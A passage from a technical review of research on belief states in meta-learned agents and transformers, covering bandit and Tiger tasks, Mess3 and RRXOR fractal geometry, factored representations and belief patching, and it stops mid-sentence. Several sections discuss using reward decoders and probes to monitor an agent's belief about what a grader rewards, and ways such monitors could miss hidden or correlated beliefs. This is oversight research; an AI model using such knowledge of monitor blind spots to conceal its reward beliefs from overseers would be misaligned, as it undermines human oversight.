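| Oracle bandit | predictive only | 6.45 / 0.08 | 51.29 / 2.33 |
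| Latent goal cart | both | 2.35 / 0.24 | 30.51 / 13.16 |

The predictive agent has the lower error in every row of the last column. Results in the third column, which is closer to what a probe measures, are mixed. In the changing bandit and both Tiger tasks, the mapping recovers the belief from the standard agent at least as accurately as from the predictive agent, so training on prediction did not make those beliefs easier to decode. It seems to have removed some of the other information in the bottleneck, which the reverse mapping cannot reconstruct from a Bayesian state.

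The last column needs some caution, because its errors are in the units of each agent's own activations. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled states to equal variance before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues don't mention this step when describing their method. Without it, an agent whose activations vary little would automatically get a low error. The third column doesn't have this problem, since both agents have to match the same Bayesian state.

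Both agents have a bottleneck of the same width, so width cannot explain the difference. The penalty on change matters more. When Kuo and colleagues removed it, the error in recovering the Bayesian state rose from 1.77 to 4.21 in the two-armed bandit and from 0.08 to 24.4 in the oracle bandit. Letting the policy's gradients reach the encoder did not consistently improve results, so the reward signal isn't necessary for a belief-like bottleneck in these tasks.

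The improvement is also mostly confined to the bottleneck. In the two-armed bandit, the error in translating Bayesian states into the recurrent layer was 21.37 for the predictive agent and 11.43 for the standard one. The predictive agent's recurrent layer therefore still seems to keep detail that the Bayesian states leave out.

### The oracle bandit

In most of these tasks, the agent already knows what is rewarded and has to find out something else, such as where the tiger is. In the oracle bandit, the hidden variable is which arm gives the highest reward. The agent gets six pulls on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that the target is arm 3. The oracle's average reward is 0.55, lower than any other arm's.

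The correct reward belief is a list of ten probabilities, all 0.1 at the start. If the agent pulls arm 4 and receives 1, the probability for arm 4 drops to zero and the other nine rise to 1/9. If it pulls the oracle instead, the target's probability goes to 1 and the rest go to zero. An agent that pulls the oracle first and then the target five times earns 0.55 + 25 = 25.55 on average, before discounting. An agent that tries the ten arms in turn until it finds the target earns 14.4 on average.

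The standard agent pulled the oracle at the start but did not use the answer consistently, whereas the predictive agent reached the optimal return. This is probably because the two agents learn what the oracle's payout means in different ways. After a payout of 0.3, the predictive agent's reward decoder should predict 5 for arm 3 and 1 for each of the other nine, so pulling any arm tests whether the bottleneck has kept the right information. The standard agent has to discover through reward alone that it should remember the number and turn it into a choice among ten arms. Wang and colleagues had used a similar task but gave the agent the answer in a form that was easier to use, with a separate input for each arm. Kuo and colleagues gave only the payout itself.

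Mapping the standard agent's bottleneck to the Bayesian belief gives an error of 6.45, but mapping its recurrent layer gives only 0.51. The recurrent layer seems to have retained most of what the oracle had revealed, while much less of it was available in the bottleneck, the layer that leads to the action. A probe on the recurrent layer could therefore correctly detect information about the target that the agent often fails to act on. The mapping could also be computing part of the belief itself, if the layer stores the number 0.3 and the mapping turns it into a belief about arm 3.

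Kuo and colleagues also put translated Bayesian beliefs into the agents' bottlenecks and let the agents act on them. The gap to the optimal return was 0.033 for the predictive agent and 0.120 for the standard agent, though both figures varied a lot between training runs. This is some evidence that the predictive agent acts on the part of its state that matches the belief. But like Mikulik and colleagues' overwriting test, this test replaces the whole state at once, so it does not isolate the belief about one arm.

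### The latent goal cart

In the latent goal cart task, an agent sets the velocity of a cart on a straight track for 30 steps. The goal is at either +1 or −1, and the agent cannot see which. It observes the cart's position $x$ and receives a reward $r$ equal to the negative of the cart's distance from the goal, plus random noise. The agent tries to increase this reward, which is also its only evidence about where the goal is.

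The Bayesian belief is a single number, the probability that the goal is at +1. If the noise is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, then for a cart between the two possible goals Bayes' rule changes the log-odds of +1 at each step by

$$\Delta = \frac{2x\,(r+1)}{\sigma^2}.$$

At the midpoint, $x=0$ and the change is zero whatever the reward, because both goals are equally far away. The agent has to move to learn anything, and it learns more the further it moves. Suppose the goal is at +1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. At $x=0.1$, a typical reward of −0.9 raises the belief from 0.5 to only 0.52. At $x=0.5$, a typical reward of −0.5 raises it from 0.5 to 0.88.

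Both agents came close to the optimal return, so their behaviour alone would not have revealed a difference. But the error in recovering the belief from the bottleneck was about ten times as high for the standard agent as for the other (2.35 compared with 0.24). From the recurrent layer, the errors were 0.64 and 0.19. The standard agent probably gains little from a precise probability, because once the evidence clearly favours one side, the best velocity is almost the same whether the belief is 0.95 or 0.99.

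In the other direction, the predictive agent's error of 13.16 is lower than the standard agent's 30.51 but still far higher than its own error in any other task. This may be because its bottleneck also has to hold the cart's position, since the decoder must predict the next position and the policy has no other source for the current one. If so, part of the mismatch comes from information that the agent needs but that a belief about the goal doesn't contain.

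### Why optimal play does not require a Bayesian state

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) explains theoretically why an agent can play optimally without a state that matches the belief. It distinguishes representations by what they must preserve. Under the weakest condition, two histories may share a representation only if every action has the same optimal value (the total future reward the agent can expect) after both. A stronger condition requires the representation to predict the expected reward and its own next state. The strongest, which corresponds to a belief, requires it to predict the expected reward and the next observation, and to be updatable from its previous state and what has just happened.

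They prove that the stronger conditions imply the weaker ones and that the reverse doesn't hold in general. They place recurrent agents trained only on reward in the weakest class. Suppose a light beside the two levers of the earlier example is mostly red in some episodes and mostly green in others, and has nothing to do with the payouts. An agent trained for reward can ignore the colour and still play perfectly, but one trained to predict observations has to track it.

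None of these conditions requires a minimal representation, so a complete record of the history satisfies all three. Prediction therefore explains why the bottleneck contains the relevant information, but not why it contains so little else. The penalty on change in Kuo and colleagues' agent is a better candidate explanation for that, as their experiment without the penalty suggests.

### Transfer to new conditions

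Kuo and colleagues argue that a better representation also helps agents generalise, and they test this in two ways. In the first test, they trained agents on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% listening accuracy and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, close to the optimum, and the standard agent's was −25.56. But the standard agent had already failed to reach the optimal return at 70% accuracy, the only Tiger setting where it fell short. Its low score at 80% may largely reflect that weaker policy rather than a separate failure to generalise.

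In the second test, agents first learned an oracle bandit in which the target was always among arms 1 to 5, then continued training with targets among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new targets faster, so its earlier training helped with the new task, but it still had to learn what the new rewards from the oracle meant.

Both tests measure return, and neither compares the agents' beliefs with the correct ones under the new conditions. An agent can generalise well in its behaviour and still hold a wrong belief. If it applies the update for 70% accuracy in a world where listening is 80% accurate, two matching sounds take its belief from 0.5 to 0.84, when the correct value is 0.94 (ignoring the tiger's moves). It might still open the right door, but someone reading its belief would need to know that it was too cautious. Kuo and colleagues call for a more comprehensive evaluation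 of generalisation.

### A reward predictor as a monitor

An agent of this kind already has a trained readout of its internal state, which normally has to come from a separate probe. At any step, a monitor could take the contents of the bottleneck, pair them with each available action, and run the reward decoder. In the oracle bandit, this would give a predicted payout for every arm before the agent pulled one. The monitor would not need to know the correct posterior, because training fits the decoder to actual rewards, and the decoder's accuracy can be checked against the rewards that follow. Kuo and colleagues used the decoders for training and did not test them as a monitoring tool.

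The architecture would also help because the policy learns about the history only through the bottleneck, and the policy's gradients never reach the encoder, so reward cannot train the encoder to hide anything there. Kuo and colleagues' results suggest that designers could keep this separation without making the beliefs harder to read, at least in small tasks.

A separate reward decoder may not always be necessary. Ni and colleagues prove that if a representation gives the correct optimal values $Q$ and can predict its own next state $z'$, then the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $z$ follows from them:

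$$R(z,a)=Q(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbf{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The value of an action includes the immediate reward and everything after it, so subtracting the later part leaves the immediate reward. This depends on the values being optimal, which is hard to verify in a large system.

A reward predictor still cannot tell apart two graders that would have given the same scores in every situation the agent has encountered. The method also relies on frequent rewards during the episode, both as inputs and as training targets, and language models usually don't receive such rewards.

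Kuo and colleagues' bottleneck is readable because they trained it to be. Its success does not imply that an ordinary agent has an equally readable belief in its activations, and their standard agent is evidence that it may not. To use this approach, developers would have to build in a bottleneck from the start or retrain an existing system, and they would have to choose the bottleneck's width. In the oracle bandit, bottlenecks of one or two numbers led to poor play and poor matches, while larger ones worked well up to 32, the largest Kuo and colleagues tried. The cart has two possible goals and the oracle bandit has ten possible targets, but nobody has a comparable list of what a grader for a language model might be rewarding.

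Prediction objectives also affect what larger networks represent. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token (the unit of text or other data the model processes). They prove that a model that does both perfectly must have a belief state at each position, meaning a sufficient statistic for the future. Predicting the next token alone does not guarantee this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens when needed.

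In one experiment, Teoh and colleagues trained models on routes through Manhattan. An ordinary transformer and the new version both chose legal turns 100% of the time on familiar kinds of route. When random detours replaced 75% of the turns the models chose, the ordinary one completed 85% of its journeys validly and the new version 95%. The new version's internal states also occupied about 53 effective dimensions, compared with 160 for the ordinary one. A version trained to predict several tokens ahead did almost as well on both measures, so much of the benefit may come from training to predict further ahead. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on standard tests rose only from 58.82% to 59.21%. The researchers did not train these models on rewards or try to read a reward belief from them.

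## Transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Teoh and colleagues pointed out that training a transformer to predict the next token does not force it to keep a belief state at each position. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary next-token training produces one anyway. They trained small transformers on sequences from sources simple enough that they could calculate the correct belief for every possible input, then looked for those beliefs in the activations. These transformers only predict tokens and never act or receive rewards, so their beliefs are about how the data is generated, not about what is rewarded.

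### Hidden states and the belief update

At each step, a hidden Markov model emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays in its current one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens. One of Shai and colleagues' examples, Zero-One-Random, passes through three states in a fixed order and emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer who doesn't know which state the model started in sees a 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer should assign a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the cycle starting again.

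In general, each token $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the machine, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ holds the observer's current probabilities for the states, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

This is the belief-state update that Kuo and colleagues used, written with matrices and without the actions. Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries.

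### One update in the Mess3 process

The main experiment uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Its matrix for A has a row for each current state and a column for each next state:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

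The matrices for B and C have the same entries with the states' roles exchanged. The entries come from a machine that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. For example, the top left entry of the matrix for A is 0.9 × 0.85.

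Before the first token, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, multiplying by the matrix gives (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025). These numbers add up to 0.3333, and dividing by that sum gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Further tokens repeat the procedure from the new belief:

| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
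| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, then A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Unlike with tosses of a single coin, the order matters here, because the state may have changed since the earlier token.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point into a smaller triangle near the first corner. Even an observer who was certain of state 2 moves to (0.374, 0.593, 0.033), and nobody who has just seen an A can give state 1 a probability lower than 0.374. B and C do the same for the other two corners. After any token, at least one state therefore has a probability of 0.37 or more, which leaves a hole in the middle of the triangle. The three possible next tokens map the whole picture, including the hole, into the three smaller triangles, and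 the token after that repeats the operation. The set of reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal, made up of three distorted copies of itself, each of which consists of three more, and so on.

This shape comes entirely from the repeated updating. Nothing in a three-state machine or a string like ABBAC resembles it, so finding it in a network's activations would be hard to explain as chance.

### Looking for the triangle in the activations

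Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer that read up to ten tokens on Mess3 sequences. Its residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to, was a vector of 64 numbers at each token position. They ran every possible input through the trained transformer and recorded the residual stream $a$ after the last layer. They then calculated the correct belief $b$ for each input and used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that made $Wa+c$ as close as possible to $b$.

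The projected activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02 in probability. The map used for the projection has only 195 adjustable parameters, too few to store a separate position for each of the 88,572 different strings of one to ten tokens.

The researchers ran three controls:

- They repeated the analysis at several points during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell as the transformer's predictions improved.
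- They fitted the map on a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, a thousand times over. The error was similar to that of the full fit.
- They kept the same set of target beliefs but assigned them to the wrong inputs. The regression then placed every input near the centre of the triangle, so it cannot draw a fractal from just any cloud of activations.

The first control addresses the weakness of Mikulik and colleagues' bandit results, where untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones. A linear map is also less able than their three-layer decoder to do the inference itself.

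On Mess3 alone, the finding could largely be another way of saying that the transformer predicts well. The probability that the next token is A equals $0.114 + 0.659\,b_1$, where $b_1$ is the belief in state 1, and the same formula holds for the other tokens and states. Any network that predicts the next token correctly must therefore have something equivalent to the belief in its last layer, however it computes its predictions. That equivalent need not be linear in the belief, because the output step exponentiates the network's scores to turn them into probabilities.

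### Beliefs that agree about the next token

The second process, RRXOR, separates the belief from the prediction. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states and leads to 36 different beliefs.

A machine at the start of a cycle and one that has just emitted a random 0 as its first bit will both emit a random bit next, so an observer who knows the state should predict 0 and 1 with equal probability in either case. If that next bit is 0, the bit after it is random for the first machine but certain to be 0 for the second. An observer who had treated the two situations as the same would have to guess, even in the second case. To predict well at every position, a system therefore has to distinguish any two histories that imply different futures, even when they give the same probabilities for the next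 token.

The trained transformer did distinguish them. Shai and colleagues compared distances between points in the activations with distances between the true beliefs and found an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Comparing the activation distances with distances between next-token predictions gave an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The activations therefore carried information about tokens beyond the next one, although the training loss measured only next-token prediction.

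No single layer, including the last, represented this geometry well. It appeared only when the researchers joined the residual streams of all the layers into one vector. The Mess3 beliefs, however, were present in individual layers and persisted to the last one. The last layer only has to predict the next token, so it can drop distinctions that don't affect that prediction. Predictions at later positions may still depend on them, but attention can retrieve them from earlier layers. Shai and colleagues cite a similar result from Pal and colleagues, who found that information about tokens further ahead is easiest to read from the middle layers of a language model.

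Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier to get. That cannot be the whole explanation, since for RRXOR too the fit improved as the transformer's predictions did. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a reward belief with a probe on one layer. A belief about how a grader will treat the finished work may be irrelevant to predicting the next token, and the last layer need not represent beliefs of that kind.

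A linear probe could also miss a belief. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Gradient descent does arrive at a linear representation, but this is an empirical finding that the theory doesn't guarantee. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, so it isn't peculiar to transformers. Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether the transformer uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. Later experiments examined what happens when someone edits the beliefs.

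### How attention approximates the update

The belief formula computes each new belief from the previous one. A recurrent network can follow it directly, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it cannot use its own output at one position to compute the next. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a transformer gets around this in Mess3.

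An attention head gives each position a weighted sum of vectors from that position and the earlier ones. The vector from a position can depend only on what is stored there, which in the first layer is the token and its place in the sequence. The head can therefore add up separate contributions from the tokens, but it cannot adjust one contribution in light of the others. Piotrowski and colleagues rewrote the belief update under this restriction. For tokens $z_1,\dots,z_d$, it becomes

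$$r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\pi\, T^{(z_s)}\,T^{\,d-s}}{\pi\, T^{(z_s)}\mathbf{1}} - \pi\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token, and $T$, the sum of the three token matrices, describes how the hidden state changes if the tokens are not observed. Each term in the sum is the change in belief that one token would cause if the observer saw only that token, adjusted for how the state could have changed in the $d-s$ steps since.

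In one setting, the machine moves to each of the other states with probability $x = 0.15$ and emits the matching token with probability $\alpha = 0.6$. An A that has just appeared raises the value for state 1 by 0.267, and this effect is multiplied by $1-3x$, or 0.55, for each step further back. Adding the effects of two As to the baseline of 0.333 gives 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747, close to the correct 0.735. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, whereas the correct belief levels off at 0.82. The sum overcounts because each A adds as much as it would if it were the only evidence, while a Bayesian observer who already expects state 1 learns less from another A.

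Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream between the attention step and the MLP, which transforms each position separately. The main principal components of the activations there formed a fractal that differed from the fractal of correct beliefs and closely matched the one the restricted formula produces. The attention head's internals also matched the formula. The vectors it passed along fell into three clusters, one for each token, which pointed towards the corners of a triangle. Its attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and fell by a factor of about $1-3x$ with each step back. The MLP then stretched and compressed the approximate fractal into the correct one.

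Examining the head's internals is important because a linear probe would have been weak evidence for the intermediate fractal. Each term of the restricted formula depends on a single token and its distance, so a linear map could compute the whole sum from a plain list of the tokens. The correct belief is not such a sum, so finding it after the MLP shows that the network has computed something a linear probe could not have extracted from the input.

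The theory also predicts that one attention head is not enough when $x$ is above 1/3. The machine is then less likely to stay in its state than to move to a given other state, so an A one step back is evidence against state 1, an A two steps back is evidence for it, and so on in alternation. This requires negative weights at every other step, but attention weights cannot be negative. Two heads should succeed if their vectors point in opposite directions. In the experiments, single-head transformers captured the geometry incompletely and predicted worse, and a second head fixed both problems in the expected way. This test changes the network's design and not its activations, but it does show that the proposed mechanism matters for performance.

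The match is closest when $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsens outside that range. Shai and colleagues' version of Mess3 has an $\alpha$ of 0.85, where the formula gives state 1 an impossible probability of 1.29 after two As. In the first two positions, the token embeddings point the opposite way from the prediction, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. They also leave open exactly how the MLP makes its correction. The ICML version of their paper extends the work to deeper transformers, whose later layers refine the first layer's approximation.

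The restricted formula fails for RRXOR. A single bit gives no information about the machine's state one or more steps later, so every term except the one for the latest token is zero. The useful evidence is in combinations of bits, such as whether a bit equals the XOR of the two before it, and one round of adding separate contributions cannot detect them. This is consistent with the RRXOR beliefs being spread over several layers, but does not prove the cause.

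### Inferring which source is active

In the experiments so far, all the training data came from a single source, and the belief was about which state that source was in. A task belief is instead about which of several sources is producing the data. Shai and colleagues studied only single sources, but they note that the beliefs in their experiments are analogous to the sufficient statistics in Ortega and colleagues' theory of meta-learning.

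*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection explicit. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without changing its weights. In the paper's setup, a program draws a random source for each training sequence, and that source generates the whole sequence. Ortega and colleagues used the same setup with tasks instead of sources, so their result about the best possible predictor applies here too.

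The same belief update works for multiple sources if we combine their hidden states into one large hidden Markov model with no transitions between sources. The belief in a source is then the total probability of its states. The two reward rules in the lever example are the simplest case. Each rule is one hidden state that never changes, and the matrix for a payout on the left lever has 0.9 and 0.3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

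In one of Riechers and colleagues' experiments, two sources produce strings of filler words with an occasional "Mr." followed by a name. The name is always Dursley in one source and Wonka in the other. The trained transformer's prediction is uncertain at the first "Mr.", but once a name has appeared, the transformer confidently predicts the same one again. A transformer can do this with an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. A recurrent network without attention cannot form an induction head, yet it reached almost the same loss at every position. Two networks can therefore infer the same thing about their source in different ways, so a probe or intervention designed for one may not work on the other.

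In another experiment, each sequence records the tosses of one coin drawn from a bag. With 29 coins, whose probabilities of heads run in equal steps from 1/30 to 29/30, a Bayesian observer starts by predicting heads with probability 0.5. If the coin drawn is fair, this prediction is optimal and the expected loss is 1 bit. After one toss, the observer gives more weight to coins that favour the side just seen, and the expected loss on the next toss rises to 1.07 bits. It falls back towards 1 bit only after many more tosses. With three coins, whose probabilities of heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the loss rises only to 1.02 bits. The transformers' losses closely followed these theoretical curves, including the early rise.

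A well-trained model's behaviour on one task depends on which other tasks it trained on and how common they were. For example, a model trained on both fair and biased coins will change its prediction after the first toss of a fair coin, while a model trained only on fair coins won't. Researchers need to know this training mixture to calculate the correct belief and compare it with a probe's output, but nobody knows the mixture for a large language model in enough detail.

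Riechers and colleagues measured the transformers' losses and did not decode the source from activations. They showed that the transformers predict as though they had inferred the source, which corresponds to the behavioural half of Mikulik and colleagues' comparison.

Simplex, the organisation where Shai and Riechers work, applied the same idea to language models in a July 2025 report. Language models are trained on text from many sources, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Python code. On this view, a few examples in a prompt help a model because they indicate which kind of source it is continuing. Simplex also suggests treating personas as sources, in which case the tone of a prompt would shift the model's belief about who is writing. Both ideas are interpretations of what language models do, and the supporting experiments used coins and other toy sources.

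### Larger models and models that act

The processes that Shai and colleagues used had three to five hidden states. Natural language would need far more states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could hold beliefs about those states only in compressed form. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for natural language, so searches for belief geometry in pretrained models need a different way to check their results.

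The compressed form may not be a list of probabilities. Simplex reports experiments on processes that would require infinitely many states in a hidden Markov model but only a few dimensions in a description that uses the rules of quantum theory or of generalisations of it. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on these processes represented the belief states of the compact description. These serve the same purpose as ordinary belief states but are harder to interpret, because their coordinates are not probabilities of separate possibilities. A researcher who lists the possible tasks and fits a probe to the probability of each may be imposing categories that the network doesn't use.

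Next-token training favours distinguishing two histories only if they lead to different future tokens. If a grader scores an answer after the episode and nothing in the text depends on the grader, this training does not favour a transformer that represents what the grader rewards. It does favour this when the text differs between graders, for instance because problems from one source always come with a test suite and those from another never do.

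An agent's actions also affect what evidence it sees. A Mess3 machine emits its next token regardless of what the transformer predicts, so every observer of the same sequence should hold the same belief. An agent in the lever example learns about the reward rule only by pulling the left lever, so its correct belief depends on its earlier choices. None of these transformers had to choose between gathering evidence and acting on its current belief.

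## Separating one belief from the others and changing it

Each transformer trained on Mess3 had to track only one three-state machine. A working agent has to track many things, such as what the user wants, whether its last command succeeded and what the grader will reward. A monitor needs to read the agent's belief about what the grader will reward separately from its other beliefs, and how hard that is depends on how the network stores them together. Two studies from 2026 examined this in small transformers for which the researchers could calculate the correct beliefs.

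### One large table or several short lists

Take two hidden factors with three possible states each. The most complete record of an observer's beliefs is a joint table of nine cells, one for every combination of states. The nine probabilities add up to 1, so eight of them can vary freely. The alternative is a separate list of three probabilities for each factor, which needs only two free numbers per list and four in total. For $N$ factors, the joint table needs $3^N-1$ dimensions and the lists need $2N$:

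| Three-state factors | Joint table | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 6 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

In a network, each list would have its own subspace, a small set of directions in the space of activations. If the subspaces are orthogonal (at right angles), changing one belief moves the activations without affecting the readings of the others.

The separate lists lose nothing if the factors are independent given everything observed so far, because the probability of any combination is then the product of the separate probabilities. Factors that start out independent stay that way if every token's matrix splits into one matrix per factor,

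$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)}\otimes T_2^{(x)}\otimes\dots\otimes T_N^{(x)},$$

where $\otimes$ means that each entry for a combination of states is the product of the factors' own entries. The network can then update each belief with its own matrix and ignore the others.

A single observation can break this condition. Suppose an agent submits an answer in plain text, and its grader either rewards only answers laid out as a table or rewards only correct ones. Each rule has a probability of 0.5, and so does the answer's being correct. The grader rejects the answer. That rules out one of the four combinations, a grader that rewards correctness and an answer that is correct, and leaves the other three equally likely. The belief that the grader rewards layout is now 2/3, and so is the belief that the answer was wrong. Multiplying the separate beliefs does not give back the joint table:

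| Combination | Correct joint belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards layout, answer correct | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Rewards layout, answer wrong | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Rewards correctness, answer correct | 0 | 1/9 |
| Rewards correctness, answer wrong | 1/3 | 2/9 |

If the agent later learns that its answer was correct, it should become certain that the grader rewards layout. An agent that kept only the two separate beliefs would still give this a probability of 2/3, because it has lost the information about how the beliefs depend on each other.

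### Five hidden processes behind one token

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of storage transformers learn. They ran five independent processes side by side. Three were Mess3 machines, each emitting one of three symbols per step. The other two were Bloch Walks, which no finite hidden Markov model can generate but whose beliefs are points in a flat disc. Like the Mess3 beliefs, these need two dimensions per process. They combined the five symbols at each step into one of 432 integers, and the transformer saw only that integer, with nothing in the data to indicate that it had five parts.

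After training, a linear map recovered all five beliefs accurately from the residual stream. It could have done so whether the beliefs were stored separately or in a joint table, because the belief about one factor is a sum of cells in that table. The researchers therefore counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations. The number fell from about 100 before training and settled at about 11, close to the 10 needed to store the correct beliefs separately and far below the 135 needed to store them jointly. Separate storage also appeared in transformers with residual streams up to 480 numbers wide, which had plenty of room for the joint table.

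To find each factor's subspace, the researchers held the symbols of four processes fixed, varied the fifth, and looked at which directions the activations moved in. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared very little. The researchers treat equal counts as a sign of orthogonality, but equal counts would show only that the subspaces have no direction in common, and such subspaces can still meet at a narrow angle. A direct measure of overlap, which is better evidence, dropped markedly during training for all ten pairs of factors, though only in the two strongest directions of each.

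The separation begins in the token embeddings, the vectors that the transformer looks up for each integer before its first layer. These varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to record the five symbols separately (two for each Mess3 symbol and three for each Bloch Walk symbol). The transformer had learned from the sequences alone which integers share a symbol.

Recurrent networks, the type used for most of the meta-learned agents described earlier, separated the factors less sharply. A simple network with 32 units needed about 10 components, and one with 64 units about 16. LSTMs spread their activity more widely, even with 32 units. All were still much closer to storing the factors separately than to storing them in a joint table.

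Separate storage can also be accurate when hidden factors influence one another. In another experiment, the symbols emitted by earlier processes changed the rules of later ones. Each token revealed every symbol, so an observer always knew which rules applied and could still update each belief separately. The transformer again used about 10 dimensions.

### When separate storage costs accuracy

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues then deliberately made separate storage inaccurate. With probability $\varepsilon$, they replaced each token with a random one. The observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. If the part of a token that belongs to one process looks very unlikely, the whole token is probably noise, and the observer should discount the other four parts too.

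Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers at noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations collapsed to roughly 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, even where a richer representation would have allowed better predictions. They stayed close to 10 dimensions when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded and the predictions improved. The researchers conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, a built-in preference that holds even when it makes predictions less accurate.

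The early collapse is well supported, but a special preference may not be needed to explain it. Gradient descent tends to first learn whatever reduces the loss most. Learning the separate beliefs probably provides most of the achievable improvement, and learning the correlations between them provides a smaller part and takes longer. At low noise, the correct beliefs also stay close to a product of separate ones, so a transformer that never learns the correlations has only slightly higher loss.

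Under either explanation, the representation may omit a correlation between two beliefs, and a monitor should allow for this. In the example of the rejected answer, a probe might correctly read a belief of 2/3 that the grader rewards layout. If the network stores only separate beliefs, the probe has missed nothing, and the agent will not draw the right conclusion when it learns that its answer was correct. But a network trained for longer may also store the correlation, in weaker directions that a probe for the reward belief alone does not use. The agent's belief would then jump to 1 when it learned that its answer was correct, and the earlier probe reading would not have shown that this could happen.

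The researchers expect frontier models to be under extreme pressure to factor their beliefs, because a joint table of everything such a model tracks could never fit in its residual stream. The dimension count makes this plausible, but it does not show which correlations a large model would keep. The model would be most likely to keep those that matter most for predicting its training data.

### Two machines in a feedback loop

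Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied hidden processes that influence each other. They call these processes agents, but each is a small random machine that takes in a symbol, changes its hidden state and emits a symbol, without receiving any reward. Each machine's output is the other's input. A transformer receives both streams of symbols and learns to predict them.

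In the main experiment, one machine was a version of Mess3 and the other a two-state process called fractal2. The symbol each machine received selected the settings for its next move. The two hidden states therefore depend on each other, but the beliefs about them stay separate, as in the one-way chain, because the observer sees every symbol that passes between the machines and can use those symbols to update each belief on its own. The belief about the second machine also has to cover its latest output, because the machines take turns. Storing the beliefs separately therefore takes five dimensions, compared with eleven for a joint table.

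A linear probe on the last layer recovered the beliefs about both machines with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992 on sequences it had not seen. With the machines' roles swapped, a probe reached at least 0.83 on the untrained network and at least 0.998 on the trained one. Most of the fit was therefore present before training, but training reduced the unexplained share of the variation by a factor of 40 to 280 across the two arrangements. Probes fitted to the beliefs from shuffled sequences explained almost nothing.

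Ehrlich and colleagues also trained transformers on rings of machines that pass symbols along, as in the game of telephone. With three, four and five machines, the number of components needed to account for 95% of the variation was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components.

### How belief patching works

To find out whether the transformer's predictions depend on the two beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one belief with the belief from another sequence, which they call belief patching:

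1. They took 1,024 sequences, calculated the correct beliefs $b_T$ and $b_U$ about the two machines, and recorded the last layer's residual stream $h$.
2. They fitted a linear map in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the activations from the beliefs: $h \approx c + E_T b_T + E_U b_U$.
3. For each sequence, they picked another at random and took its belief about one machine, $b_T'$, at the same position.
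4. They added $E_T(b_T'-b_T)$ to the activations at the last position and let the transformer finish its prediction.
5. They compared this prediction with the one a Bayesian observer would make from $b_T'$ and the unchanged $b_U$.

The score is the share of the gap to this target that the edit closes:

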